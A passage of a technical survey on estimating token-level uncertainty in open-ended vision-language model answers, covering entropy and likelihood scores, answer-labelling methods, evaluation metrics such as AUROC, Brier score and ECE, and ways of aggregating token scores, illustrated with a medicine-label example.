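# Estimating and training token-level uncertainty in open-ended answers from vision-language models

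## How a vision-language model writes an answer and where its uncertainty appears

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use these models to read documents, describe scenes and answer questions about photographs. A wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so users can't easily tell them apart by the wording. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a number that should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong.

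A vision-language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Token-level methods use these probabilities to estimate how uncertain the answer is, and obtaining them takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces them as it writes. The estimate is fairly easy to make when the model picks from a list of options. It is harder for an open-ended answer, which the model words itself and which may run from one word to several paragraphs.

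Suppose someone photographs a box of 50 mg tablets and asks, "What strength are these tablets?" The print in the photo is slightly blurred.

### From the photo to the first word

Many current models have three parts, which the Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, describe for their own family of models: a vision encoder, a "merger" and a large language model. The encoder cuts the photo into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. The merger compresses neighbouring patches and converts the result into the format that the language model uses for words. What comes out are image tokens. They enter the language model in one sequence with the text tokens of the question. (Other designs bring the image in at other points, which matters for measuring its influence.)

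The compression can be severe. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 splits an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them into 256 image tokens. Each token therefore covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which can contain several digits of small print. The model in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) merges only two-by-two blocks of patches, so the same image would yield 1,024 tokens. If the difference between a 5 and a 6 is lost at this stage, the language model can only infer the digit from the surrounding words.

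*Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) describes how a vision-language model writes an answer one token at a time. The language model processes the whole sequence and produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. The system picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

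Two common ways to choose each token are greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, and sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, the same photo and question can produce "50 mg" on one run and "60 mg" on the next.

### One next-token distribution, worked through

A real vocabulary is very large, but four candidates are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the model's logits for the first token of the answer are 3 for "50", 2 for "60", 1 for "The" and 0 for "80". These numbers are invented. Softmax gives token *i* the probability

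p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ),

where z(i) is the token's logit, the sum runs over all candidates, and τ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when it is below 1 and flattens it when it is above 1.

| Temperature | "50" | "60" | "The" | "80" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1.25 |

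The last column is token entropy, H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), with natural logarithms. It measures how widely the probability spreads over the candidates. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and with four candidates it peaks at log 4, about 1.39, when all four are equally likely. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) lists entropy as one of two common token-level scores. The other is negative log-likelihood, which depends only on the probability of the token the system wrote. At temperature 1, the negative log-likelihood of "50" is −log 0.64, or 0.44. If sampling had produced "60", it would be 1.44, while the entropy would stay at 0.95.

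Temperature changes every number in the table but not the order of the candidates, so an entropy figure means little unless we know the temperature used to compute it. The temperature can vary even within one experiment. In *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, Liu, Wang and He (2025) used a temperature of 10⁻¹⁵, which is effectively greedy decoding, to get the answer they graded, and 0.9 to draw samples.

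The candidate "The" probably begins a correct sentence, such as "The tablets are 50 mg each". Some of the entropy at this position is therefore unrelated to the blurred digit.

To get from tokens to an answer, we multiply. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T,

P(answer | image, question) = Π p(y_t | image, question, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

If the model gives "50" a probability of 0.64, then "mg" 0.98 and then the end token 0.99, the probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.62. Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025) point out in *HARMONY* that this product penalizes long answers. Ten tokens at 0.95 each come to about 0.60 and thirty come to about 0.21, even if the longer answer states the same fact and only adds a polite sentence.

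### What training does to the probabilities

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages with different aims. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives high probability to each next token in a large body of text and captioned images. The Qwen Team first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained the whole model on roughly two trillion more.

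Supervised fine-tuning continues this next-token training on a smaller, curated set of questions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Qwen3-VL went through both, and in between it learned from stronger models.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to do such fine-tuning. In its usual form it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a correction of rank 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. (Shapourian and colleagues use LoRA in a less common way: they train the corrections alongside the original weights and switch them on only for image tokens.)

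Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that these stages pull the probabilities towards different targets, none of which is the chance that an answer is true. Pretraining fits the probabilities to the frequencies of text, and fine-tuning on instructions fits them to good responses. A reward applies to a single answer, so the model maximizes it by putting all its probability on the best-scoring answer, although developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model near its earlier distribution.

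### Why a token probability is not the chance of being right

A correct answer can have a low probability because it shares probability with other correct answers. A model asked what the cat in a photo is lying on might give "sofa" a probability of 0.48 and "couch" 0.46. Both words are correct, so the model's chance of answering correctly is at least 0.94, yet whichever word it writes will have a probability below one half. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this effect in text-only models, where wordings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for a finite total probability.

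Adding up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning works for synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch", but Wagner and Abend doubt that it extends much further. They ask how to group an answer such as "probably heads" when the alternatives are heads and tails. Longer answers make several claims, and two versions may agree on some of them and differ on others.

The opposite failure, in which a wrong answer is close to certain at every token, is more dangerous. Hoche and colleagues give the example of a photo of a blue orange. Asked for its colour, a model may confidently answer "orange" because of its language prior, which is what the words alone lead it to expect. In the same way, a familiar drug name on the tablet box could lead the model to give the most common dose. Mushtaq and colleagues show the model LLaVA-7B giving confident wrong answers to unanswerable questions in VizWiz,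 a collection of photos that blind and visually impaired people took and asked about. They also note that probabilities can rise as a sentence proceeds, whether or not the image supports it, because the model predicts each new token from more text.

Running the model again doesn't always expose the error. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, show an ambiguous photo of a bag for which the model answers "pouch" on every sample. Other answers, including "bag", appeared only when they altered the image slightly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, distinguish arbitrary errors from consistent ones in text-only models. In their example of an arbitrary error, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.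 Arbitrary errors show up in the spread of the probabilities, but consistent errors, which the model learned from its training data, may not.

Wagner and Abend argue that we should expect this overconfidence from a system that gives its best guess. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who wants to guess right as often as possible should say "heads" every time. Their probability of saying "heads" is then 1, but they are right only 60% of the time. Wagner and Abend therefore consider it a category error to treat the probability of giving an answer as an estimate of the probability that it is correct. They recommend having the model write a probability as part of its output, though they concede that current models often do this poorly.

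I think the argument succeeds against reading token probabilities as percentages. It doesn't show that they are useless.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports 3,800 predictions by two small models on photos with six kinds of realistic damage. One model wrote the same confidence every time, and the other rarely wrote one. Token probabilities from the same predictions separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, and 0.5 is guessing. Typical results were lower, and the study covers only two small models, but it shows that a score can sort answers well without being a reliable estimate of the chance that an answer is right.

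### Sorting answers and matching frequencies

Discrimination and calibration are separate properties of a confidence score. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions about medicine labels correctly. If it gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, its discrimination is perfect, because a cutoff between the two values catches every mistake. But its calibration is terrible, because every answer with 98% confidence is wrong. If it instead gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.70, its calibration on this set is perfect, but the scores don't help find the 30 mistakes. Rescaling the scores afterward can often correct the first problem without changing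 the ranking, but it can't fix the second, because a constant score stays constant when rescaled.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even a score that ranks well combines different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the input, when several answers are valid or the image doesn't contain enough information to answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as when a label in the image is sharp but the model never learned what an abbreviation on it means.

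Liu and colleagues give an exact split for cases where we already know which answers are valid:

total entropy = epistemic entropy + P(correct) × aleatoric entropy.

We compute the epistemic part of the uncertainty by treating all valid answers as one outcome and taking the entropy over that outcome and each of the wrong answers. We compute the aleatoric part by rescaling the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to 1 and taking the entropy over them.

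A vaguer question about the tablet box, "What number is on it?", has two correct answers, "50" and "28", if the strength is 50 mg and the box holds 28 tablets. Suppose the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.48 and 0.42, and gives 0.06 and 0.04 to the misreadings "60" and "23". Total entropy is 1.01, of which 0.39 is epistemic and 0.62 comes from the choice between two correct answers. The earlier question about strength had a lower entropy at temperature 1, 0.95, but the misreadings "60" and "80" held 27% of the probability instead of 10%, so entropy alone ranks the two questions in the wrong order by risk of misreading.

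The split requires knowing the correct answers, so it can be used for analysis but not in live use. Liu and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. Each question had four options, two of them correct. They found that incidental features of a prompt, such as phrasing or option order, shift the measured uncertainty most where the model is least confident, and tend to make it look more confident than it is. Averaging GPT-4o's answer probabilities over ten rephrased prompts raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78 on one dataset and from 0.58 to 0.65 on the other. Ten repetitions of an unchanged prompt helped much less, so most of the gain seems to come from the rewording.

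Uncertainty from an unreadable image is hard to classify under this scheme. *FUSE* (2026) counts noise in the input as aleatoric, while Huy and colleagues discuss visual ambiguity in terms of epistemic uncertainty. Training cannot recover a digit that the camera failed to capture, so the uncertainty is irreducible for this photo, but a second photo may remove it. The aleatoric label also covers uncertainty among several valid answers, which is harmless, and Liu and colleagues have good reason to treat that part of the entropy as noise. But an unreadable digit makes errors more likely, so an estimate that filtered out this uncertainty would miss the cases a patient should worry about.

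### What the estimate is for

The simplest use of a confidence score is abstention. Mushtaq and colleagues choose a threshold on a set of questions with known answers, then give an answer if its confidence is above the threshold and output "I don't know" otherwise. The same rule can send the question to a pharmacist instead. Abstention depends mostly on discrimination. Calibration matters when someone wants to interpret the confidence score itself, or weigh the risk of a wrong dose against the pharmacist's time.

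A better system would match its response to the source of the doubt. It would ask the user to clarify "What number is on it?", consult a person or a reference source about an unfamiliar abbreviation, and request another photo if a digit is blurred. *AQuA* (2026) criticizes earlier work for training models either to abstain or always to ask for clarification, and proposes choosing a response based on the type and degree of ambiguity.

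Token probabilities can't reliably trigger that last request. In the experiments with two small models, severe underexposure made accuracy drop sharply, but neither the token probabilities nor the stated confidence changed in response. The study therefore recommends checking image quality separately before the model answers.

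## Judging answers and scoring uncertainty estimates

To test an uncertainty estimate, researchers give a model questions with known answers, label each of its answers right or wrong, and check how well the uncertainty scores fit the labels. How they assign the labels and which metric they use to compare labels with scores can each change the result more than switching to a different estimation method would.

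### Deciding whether an answer is right

Suppose the dataset's reference answer to "What strength are these tablets?", asked about the earlier photo of the tablet box, is "50 mg". Ten people also answered the question. Seven wrote "50 mg", two wrote "50", and one misread the box and wrote "60 mg". The table below shows how four common methods would treat five possible answers from a model. In the last column, we assume the judge is competent.

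| Model's answer | Exact match | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | Annotator agreement | Judge of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "50 mg" | right | right (1.00) | 1.00 | right |
| "50" | wrong | right (0.67) | 0.67 | probably right |
| "The tablets are 50 mg each" | wrong | right (0.50) | 0 | right |
| "60 mg" | wrong | right (0.50) | 0.33 | wrong |
| A 22-word sentence containing "50 mg" | wrong | wrong (0.17) | 0 | right |

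Exact match accepts an answer only if its text matches the reference, usually after capitalization and punctuation are standardized. It works for one-word answers but rejects nearly every full sentence.

ROUGE-L measures word overlap by finding the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the answer has m words and the reference has n, the usual version of the score is 2L/(m + n). The misreading "60 mg" shares one word with the reference "50 mg", so it scores 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. The correct sentence "The tablets are 50 mg each" shares two words and scores 4/(6 + 2), which is also 0.5. With a two-word reference, any answer of 12 words or more scores below 0.3, even if it contains the reference word for word.

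Annotator agreement scores a model's answer against several human answers. The standard version, VQA accuracy, divides the number of people who gave the model's exact answer by three and caps the result at 1, as Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) explain in *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*. It still compares strings, so a correct sentence that no annotator wrote scores zero. Computing AUROC also requires a yes-or-no label, so someone has to choose a cutoff for the partial scores.

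In *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024) count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3. To justify this cutoff, they cite earlier work in which it closely matched human ratings on two text-only datasets, CoQA and TriviaQA. But they also use it for OK-VQA, a dataset of image questions that require outside knowledge. One fine-tuned model got 51.0% of those questions right by exact match and 58.9% by the ROUGE-L rule, so the choice of method changes the label of about 8% of its answers.

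The cutoff varies between papers. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) list evaluations that use a ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.5 and others that try cutoffs from 0.1 to 1.0. They found that the best cutoff depends on the task and on how wordy the model is, and that a bad cutoff can give almost every answer the same label.

Recent work on vision-language models mostly uses another language model as the judge. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, give GPT-4o the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and ask whether the two answers match in meaning. Hoche and colleagues use the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and accept an answer that agrees with any of the dataset's valid ones. Neither judge receives the image, so either can mark a correct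 answer wrong when the reference is incomplete. For example, if a box in the image has both "50" and "28" printed on it, and the reference answer to "What number is on it?" is "50", the judge may reject "28".

### How often judges are wrong

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares correctness labels from ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o-mini judge with human ratings of answers from Mistral-7B, a text-only model. Three people rated 200 answers to questions that users had typed into Google, including a balanced number of cases in which the two methods disagreed. If errors are the class to detect, as in the paper's introduction, both methods caught 96% of them. But the raters agreed with only 74% of the judge's "wrong" labels and 40% of ROUGE-L's.

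The sample favours disputed cases, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary answers. ROUGE-L did better on the full datasets when scored against the judge's labels as ground truth, with a precision of 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for a Llama model. But the judge isn't a substitute for human labels, because it is wrong about a quarter of the time when it rejects a disputed answer.

Santilli and colleagues collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers, also from text-only models. Language-model judges agreed most closely with the human ratings. A version of ROUGE-L that only checks whether the answer contains every word of the reference in order came second. It ignores length, but a model can exploit it by listing several answers, such as "50 mg or 60 mg".

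Santilli and colleagues recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with human judgments before using it on a new task. This applies to visual questions, since neither study included images. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the uncertainty method, because its mistakes would then affect both the correctness labels and the uncertainty scores. For example, P(true) is the probability a model gives to "true" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false. If the same model also supplied the labels, P(true) would look better than it is.

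A single wrong claim can make the judge reject a whole long description, and Seifi and colleagues point out that their labels don't distinguish invented content from omissions or excessive caution. Labelling each claim separately avoids this but takes more work.

### When people disagree

A single reference answer also hides disagreement among people. Lan and colleagues studied this with VQA 2.0, a dataset in which ten annotators answered each question about a photo and said whether they were confident (yes, maybe or no). The researchers converted these replies to 1, 0.5 and 0.01, then averaged them for each distinct answer and again across answers to get one confidence level per question. They then sorted the questions into three equal groups.

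Lan and colleagues tested LXMERT on 15,408 questions and the stronger BEiT3 on 3,248. Both models choose from a fixed list of answers, so the study is more useful for understanding labels than free-form writing. VQA accuracy was lower on the questions where annotators were least confident than on those where they were most confident, falling from 0.92 to 0.76 for BEiT3 and from 0.76 to 0.58 for LXMERT.

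Accuracy only considers the model's top answer. To compare all the answers, the study measured how far the model's probabilities were from a distribution built from the annotators' replies. It used three measures:

- total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions;
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows quickly when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that people gave;
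- the gap between the two entropies.

On all three, both models were closest to the annotators on the questions where the annotators were least confident. BEiT3's KL divergence was 1.41 on those questions and 2.15 on the ones where annotators were most confident. Lan and colleagues suggest that when one answer dominates, the models learn that answer and ignore the others.

This is probably due in part to how the study builds the human distribution, which averages the confidences for each answer regardless of how many people gave it. One confident dissenter can therefore outweigh a majority. In the study's own example, two of four annotators answered "blue and gray", with confidences of 1 and 0.5, and one answered "blue" with a confidence of 1. The distribution gives "blue and gray" 0.27 and "blue" 0.36. A model that favours the majority answer will therefore appear to disagree with people,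 especially where nearly all of them agree.

The study also shows that matching a model's confidence to its accuracy can conflict with matching its probabilities to the spread of human answers. Lan and colleagues got the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by rescaling BEiT3's probabilities with a temperature of 0.6. This reduced ECE from 0.094 to 0.039, but the KL divergence between the annotators' and the model's answer distributions rose from 1.70 to 3.23. A temperature of 2.0 reduced the divergence to 0.65. A probability of 0.7 might mean a 70% chance that the answer is right, or that 70% of people would give it. Someone deciding whether to trust a reading of a medicine label needs the chance that it is right.

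### Five metrics on ten answers

Once the answers are labeled, we can score the uncertainty estimate in several ways. The table below lists ten invented answers, sorted by confidence. The last column in each row gives the error rate if the system answers that row's question and every one above it, and abstains on the rest.

| Confidence | Label | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 0% |
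| 0.90 | right | 0% |
| 0.85 | wrong | 33% |
| 0.80 | right | 25% |
| 0.75 | right | 20% |
| 0.70 | right | 17% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 29% |
| 0.50 | right | 25% |
| 0.40 | wrong | 33% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 40% |

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the lower confidence, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.85 has two right answers above it, the one at 0.60 has five, and those at 0.40 and 0.30 have six each. That makes 19 correctly ordered pairs and an AUROC of 19/24, or 0.79.

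The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)².

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. For these answers it is 0.179, and the wrong answer given 0.85 confidence accounts for 40% of it.

ECE sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

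ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

With two bins split at 0.65, the upper bin has six answers, an average confidence of 0.825 and an accuracy of 0.833. The lower bin has four answers, an average confidence of 0.45 and an accuracy of 0.25. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.008 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.085.

The accuracy-rejection curve shows how accuracy changes as the system rejects its least confident answers first. Krishnan and colleagues report the area under this curve. A simple way to calculate it is to average the accuracy over every possible cutoff, from keeping one answer to keeping all ten. That gives 0.78 here, compared with 0.60 on average for random ordering and 0.89 for perfect ordering. The area depends heavily on the model's accuracy, so a more accurate model can get a larger area even with a worse uncertainty score.

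Coverage at risk is the largest share of questions the system can answer while keeping its error rate at or below a set limit. Seifi and colleagues credit the measure to *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead and colleagues, 2022), which deals with selective visual question answering, where a model may abstain instead of answering wrongly. With a limit of 20%, coverage in the example is 0.6. The error rate exceeds the limit at the third and fourth answers but falls to 17% at the sixth.

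AUROC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve and coverage at risk use the confidence scores only to rank the answers. If we halve every confidence, all three stay the same, but the Brier score rises to 0.265 and the two-bin ECE to 0.26.

A constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping to find mistakes, as in the earlier medicine-label example. Here is how a constant confidence of 0.6, the model's accuracy on this set, scores on each of the five metrics.

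| Metric | Original scores | Constant 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.179 | 0.240 |
| ECE, two bins | 0.085 | 0 |
| Area under accuracy-rejection curve | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Coverage at 20% risk | 0.6 | 0 |

The constant forecast has zero coverage because any cutoff accepts either all ten answers, four of which are wrong, or none. Its ECE is still perfect, so a paper that reports a low ECE also needs to report a ranking metric or a Brier score. Seifi and colleagues include a constant forecast as a baseline for this reason.

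### The most that perfect ranking can achieve

Even a perfect uncertainty score can't reach full coverage if the model makes too many mistakes. Let the model's accuracy be a, the permitted error rate r, and the number of questions N. With perfect ranking, the system answers all aN questions that it gets right and then adds w wrong answers until it reaches the limit:

w/(aN + w) = r, so w = raN/(1 − r).

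Adding the right answers and dividing by N gives the ceiling:

maximum coverage = (aN + w)/N = a/(1 − r).

If a is greater than 1 − r, the formula gives a value above 1, but the real ceiling is 1 because the system can answer everything.

For the ten answers, a is 0.6 and r is 0.2, so the formula gives a maximum coverage of 0.75. With ten questions, however, coverage must be a multiple of 0.1. Six right answers and one wrong one have an error rate of 14%, and a second wrong answer would raise it to 25%, which exceeds r. The highest achievable coverage is therefore 0.7, close to the example's 0.6.

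Coverage figures are hard to interpret without this ceiling. In tests by Seifi and colleagues, token entropy measured at a low temperature had an AUROC of only 0.58 for InternVL2-26B on the multiple-choice dataset ScienceQA. Coverage at 20% risk was still 1.00, because the model could answer every question and get no more than 20% wrong.

Averaging accuracy across datasets before calculating the ceiling can also distort it. Seifi and colleagues apply the formula to the average accuracy on their three short-answer datasets, 62%, and get a ceiling of 0.78. The accuracies on the individual datasets are 84.9%, 45.8% and 55.4%. If we instead calculate a ceiling for each dataset, capping the first at 1, the average ceiling is about 0.76. The difference is small here, but it would grow with a mix of very easy and very hard datasets.

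### Common ways to get a misleading result

ECE depends on the bins. For the ten answers, it is 0.075 with one bin, 0.085 with two and 0.315 with ten of equal width. The ten-bin figure rises to 0.335 if each bin includes its upper edge instead of its lower one. Larger datasets reduce these differences, but two ECEs are comparable only if they are calculated with the same bins.

Small test sets make every metric unstable. If the judge had wrongly accepted the answer at 0.85, AUROC would have risen from 0.79 to 0.95 and coverage from 0.6 to 0.8. Real test sets are larger, but some are still small. LLaVA-Bench, which Seifi and colleagues use for long answers, has 60 questions. For one model with an AUROC of 0.72 on a set that size, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of about ±0.13. Seifi and colleagues average over twelve models and report that AUROC varies by at most 0.01 between random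 seeds, but the questions are the same for every seed, so this doesn't show how much AUROC would vary with different questions. Hoche and colleagues report 95% intervals for their averages over seven models. These range from 0.008 on OK-VQA to 0.027 on VQA-RAD, a dataset of radiology questions, so a lead of 0.02 could be convincing on OK-VQA but mean little on VQA-RAD.

Choosing a threshold on the test data is another source of error. Coverage at risk does this by definition, because it uses the test labels to find the best cutoff. Someone deploying the system has to choose the cutoff in advance, and the 0.70 cutoff from the ten-answer example may not keep errors below 20% on new questions.

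Seifi and colleagues address this with a second metric, which measures how often a fixed threshold correctly classifies an answer as right or wrong. They choose the threshold on up to 60 questions from each dataset but evaluate on the full datasets, including those questions. Those questions could make up all of LLaVA-Bench, although using one threshold for all the datasets limits how much this can raise the scores. Lan and colleagues also seem to have chosen their temperatures on the same questions they report results on. Hoche and colleagues tune their settings on training data, which is safer.

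Label errors do less harm when they are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Suppose a share α of the answers labelled right are really wrong, and a share β of those labelled wrong are really right. If the mistakes are independent of the score, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − α − β).

If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking of methods stays the same on average.

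The ranking of uncertainty methods can change if the label errors and the uncertainty score share a cause, and the best-documented cause is answer length. Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low confidence, and ROUGE-L also gives them low marks. A long correct answer is then counted as an error that the uncertainty score detected. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling answers and found that the ranking changed with the label. Using answer length alone as the uncertainty score was competitive under many overlap-based labels but came last under language-model judges.

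*The Illusion of Progress* reports that repeating an answer's sentences four times raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L labels from 0.852 to 0.964 on one dataset, even though repetition adds no information.

Length can still help identify wrong answers, because they tend to be longer. In the same paper, with a judge's labels, average answer length had an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.64 for perplexity, a score based on token probabilities, and 0.73 for semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. Length did less well against the other methods on Llama. An evaluation should include length as a baseline, since a more complicated method isn't worth using if it can't beat it.

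All this makes it risky to compare AUROCs from papers that label answers differently. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity has an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral on one dataset with ROUGE-L labels, but 0.584 with a judge's labels. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but that divides the difference by the lower number. Dividing by the higher one gives 31%. Switching to the judge's labels can also raise the AUROC, as it does for semantic entropy with Llama on the trivia dataset (from 0.769 to 0.832).

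The way answers are labeled can differ even within one paper. In their main table, Krishnan and colleagues report an area under the accuracy-rejection curve of 0.94 for token entropy with one fine-tuned text model on CoQA. A later table that uses exact match gives 0.82. Their OK-VQA figures are identical in both tables, so the main table appears to mix two kinds of label. A comparison of methods from different papers should use the original answers, all labeled by the same judge.

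## Turning token probabilities into one score for an answer

Every metric in the last section needs one uncertainty score per answer, but a vision-language model produces a probability distribution for every token. The system records each distribution as the model generates the answer, converts it into a score for that token, and then combines the token scores into one score for the answer.

Many sampling settings discard unlikely candidate tokens and rescale the rest, so probabilities saved after sampling can make the model look much more certain than its original ones do. Saving the raw logits and computing the probabilities at temperature 1 is safer, and can also make entropy more useful (discussed in the comparison of methods). Commercial services may not provide the raw logits. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii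 and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 through an interface that returned at most five candidates per position. These usually include the token the model wrote, but they aren't enough to compute an exact entropy.

### Scoring each token

Suppose a photo shows another medicine box, and the model describes the contents as "ibuprofen 200 mg tablets". To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each word as one token and ignore the end token. The model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.55, 0.40, 0.99 and 0.80. At the second position, its candidates are "200" at 0.40, "400" at 0.38, "tablets" at 0.12 and "300" at 0.10. All these numbers are invented.

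The negative log-likelihood of "200" is −log 0.40, or 0.92. This measure requires only one probability per token, so it works with almost any service that returns probabilities.

Maximum probability is the probability of the top candidate, whether or not the system wrote it. Subtracting it from 1 gives an uncertainty score, here 0.60. Under greedy decoding, this score ranks tokens the same way as negative log-likelihood. The two differ under sampling. If the system had drawn "300", the negative log-likelihood would be 2.30 and the maximum-probability score would still be 0.60. Fadeeva and colleagues use "maximum probability" differently, to mean 1 minus the product of the token probabilities over a whole claim.

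Entropy uses every candidate and comes to 1.22 at this position. It would be 3.13 at a position where the top token also has probability 0.40 but the other 0.60 is spread over sixty tokens at 0.01 each. If those sixty tokens are other numbers, the print is probably unreadable, but if they are different ways to continue the sentence, the higher entropy is unrelated to the medicine.

On photos, the choice between entropy and maximum probability seems to matter little. In experiments by Hoche and colleagues, their average AUROCs were within 0.016 of each other on all four datasets, and neither was always higher.

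### Adding, averaging or taking the worst token

The sum of the tokens' negative log-likelihoods is the negative log-probability of the whole answer. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the mean, and the exponential of the mean is perplexity. The maximum negative log-likelihood depends only on the least probable token.

Now suppose the model puts "The label says" in front of the same answer. The three new tokens each have a probability of 0.98 and, for simplicity, the other four keep their original probabilities.

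| Score | Short answer | With "The label says" |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Sum of negative log-likelihoods | 1.75 | 1.81 |
| Mean negative log-likelihood | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Maximum negative log-likelihood | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The mean token uncertainty is about 40% lower for the long answer than for the short one, although the model's uncertainty about the drug and the strength is no lower. A system that abstains when the mean exceeds 0.3 would withhold the short answer and give the long one. The maximum is the same for both answers, and the sum is slightly higher for the long one.

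Summing token uncertainties makes sense when one wrong token ruins the answer, because the sum accounts for every place where the answer could have gone differently. But it treats a different wording as a different answer, and it grows with every token. The mean makes answers of different lengths comparable, but low uncertainty on easy words can mask high uncertainty on a hard one.

Taking the maximum keeps filler from masking a doubtful number, but the worst token may itself be filler. If the model could have opened the sentence in many ways and gave "The" a probability of only 0.30, that word would set the maximum at 1.20. The maximum also leaves out any doubt beyond the worst token. If the probability of "ibuprofen" dropped from 0.55 to 0.40, the maximum would stay at 0.92, even though the model would be less sure of the drug.

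Some papers average the token probabilities instead of their logarithms. *CoT-UQ* (2025) lists this average and the minimum probability as common baselines. The minimum ranks answers exactly as the maximum negative log-likelihood does. One unlikely token lowers the plain average much less than it lowers the average of logarithms. For example, three tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.01 have an average probability of 0.75, but their mean negative log-likelihood corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.31.

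Tests on text-only models don't settle which rule is best. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report an average AUROC of 0.675 for the sum and 0.644 for the mean with instruction-tuned models. With older models that were only pretrained, the mean did better, at 0.712 compared with 0.643 for the sum. The labels may explain part of this reversal. Both tests labelled answers using ROUGE-L, whose bias against long answers can help the sum, and the test that favoured the sum used a stricter cutoff (0.5 instead of 0.3).

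Fadeeva and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the maximum token entropy over a claim did noticeably better than the average. Their claims were single facts from biographies, such as a year of birth, where any error would be in one or two words. The maximum is therefore a sensible default for short factual answers. The mean and the sum use the same token entropies, so they can be tested alongside it on labelled data with almost no extra computation.

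### An early test on image captions

*Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* (Petryk, Darrell and colleagues, 2023) applied token scores to images before most of the models discussed here existed. The researchers fine-tuned the model OFA to write captions, then gave it an image and a finished caption. They recorded the probability OFA assigned to each caption token, given the image and the tokens before it. They left out the end token because earlier work had found its probability poorly calibrated.

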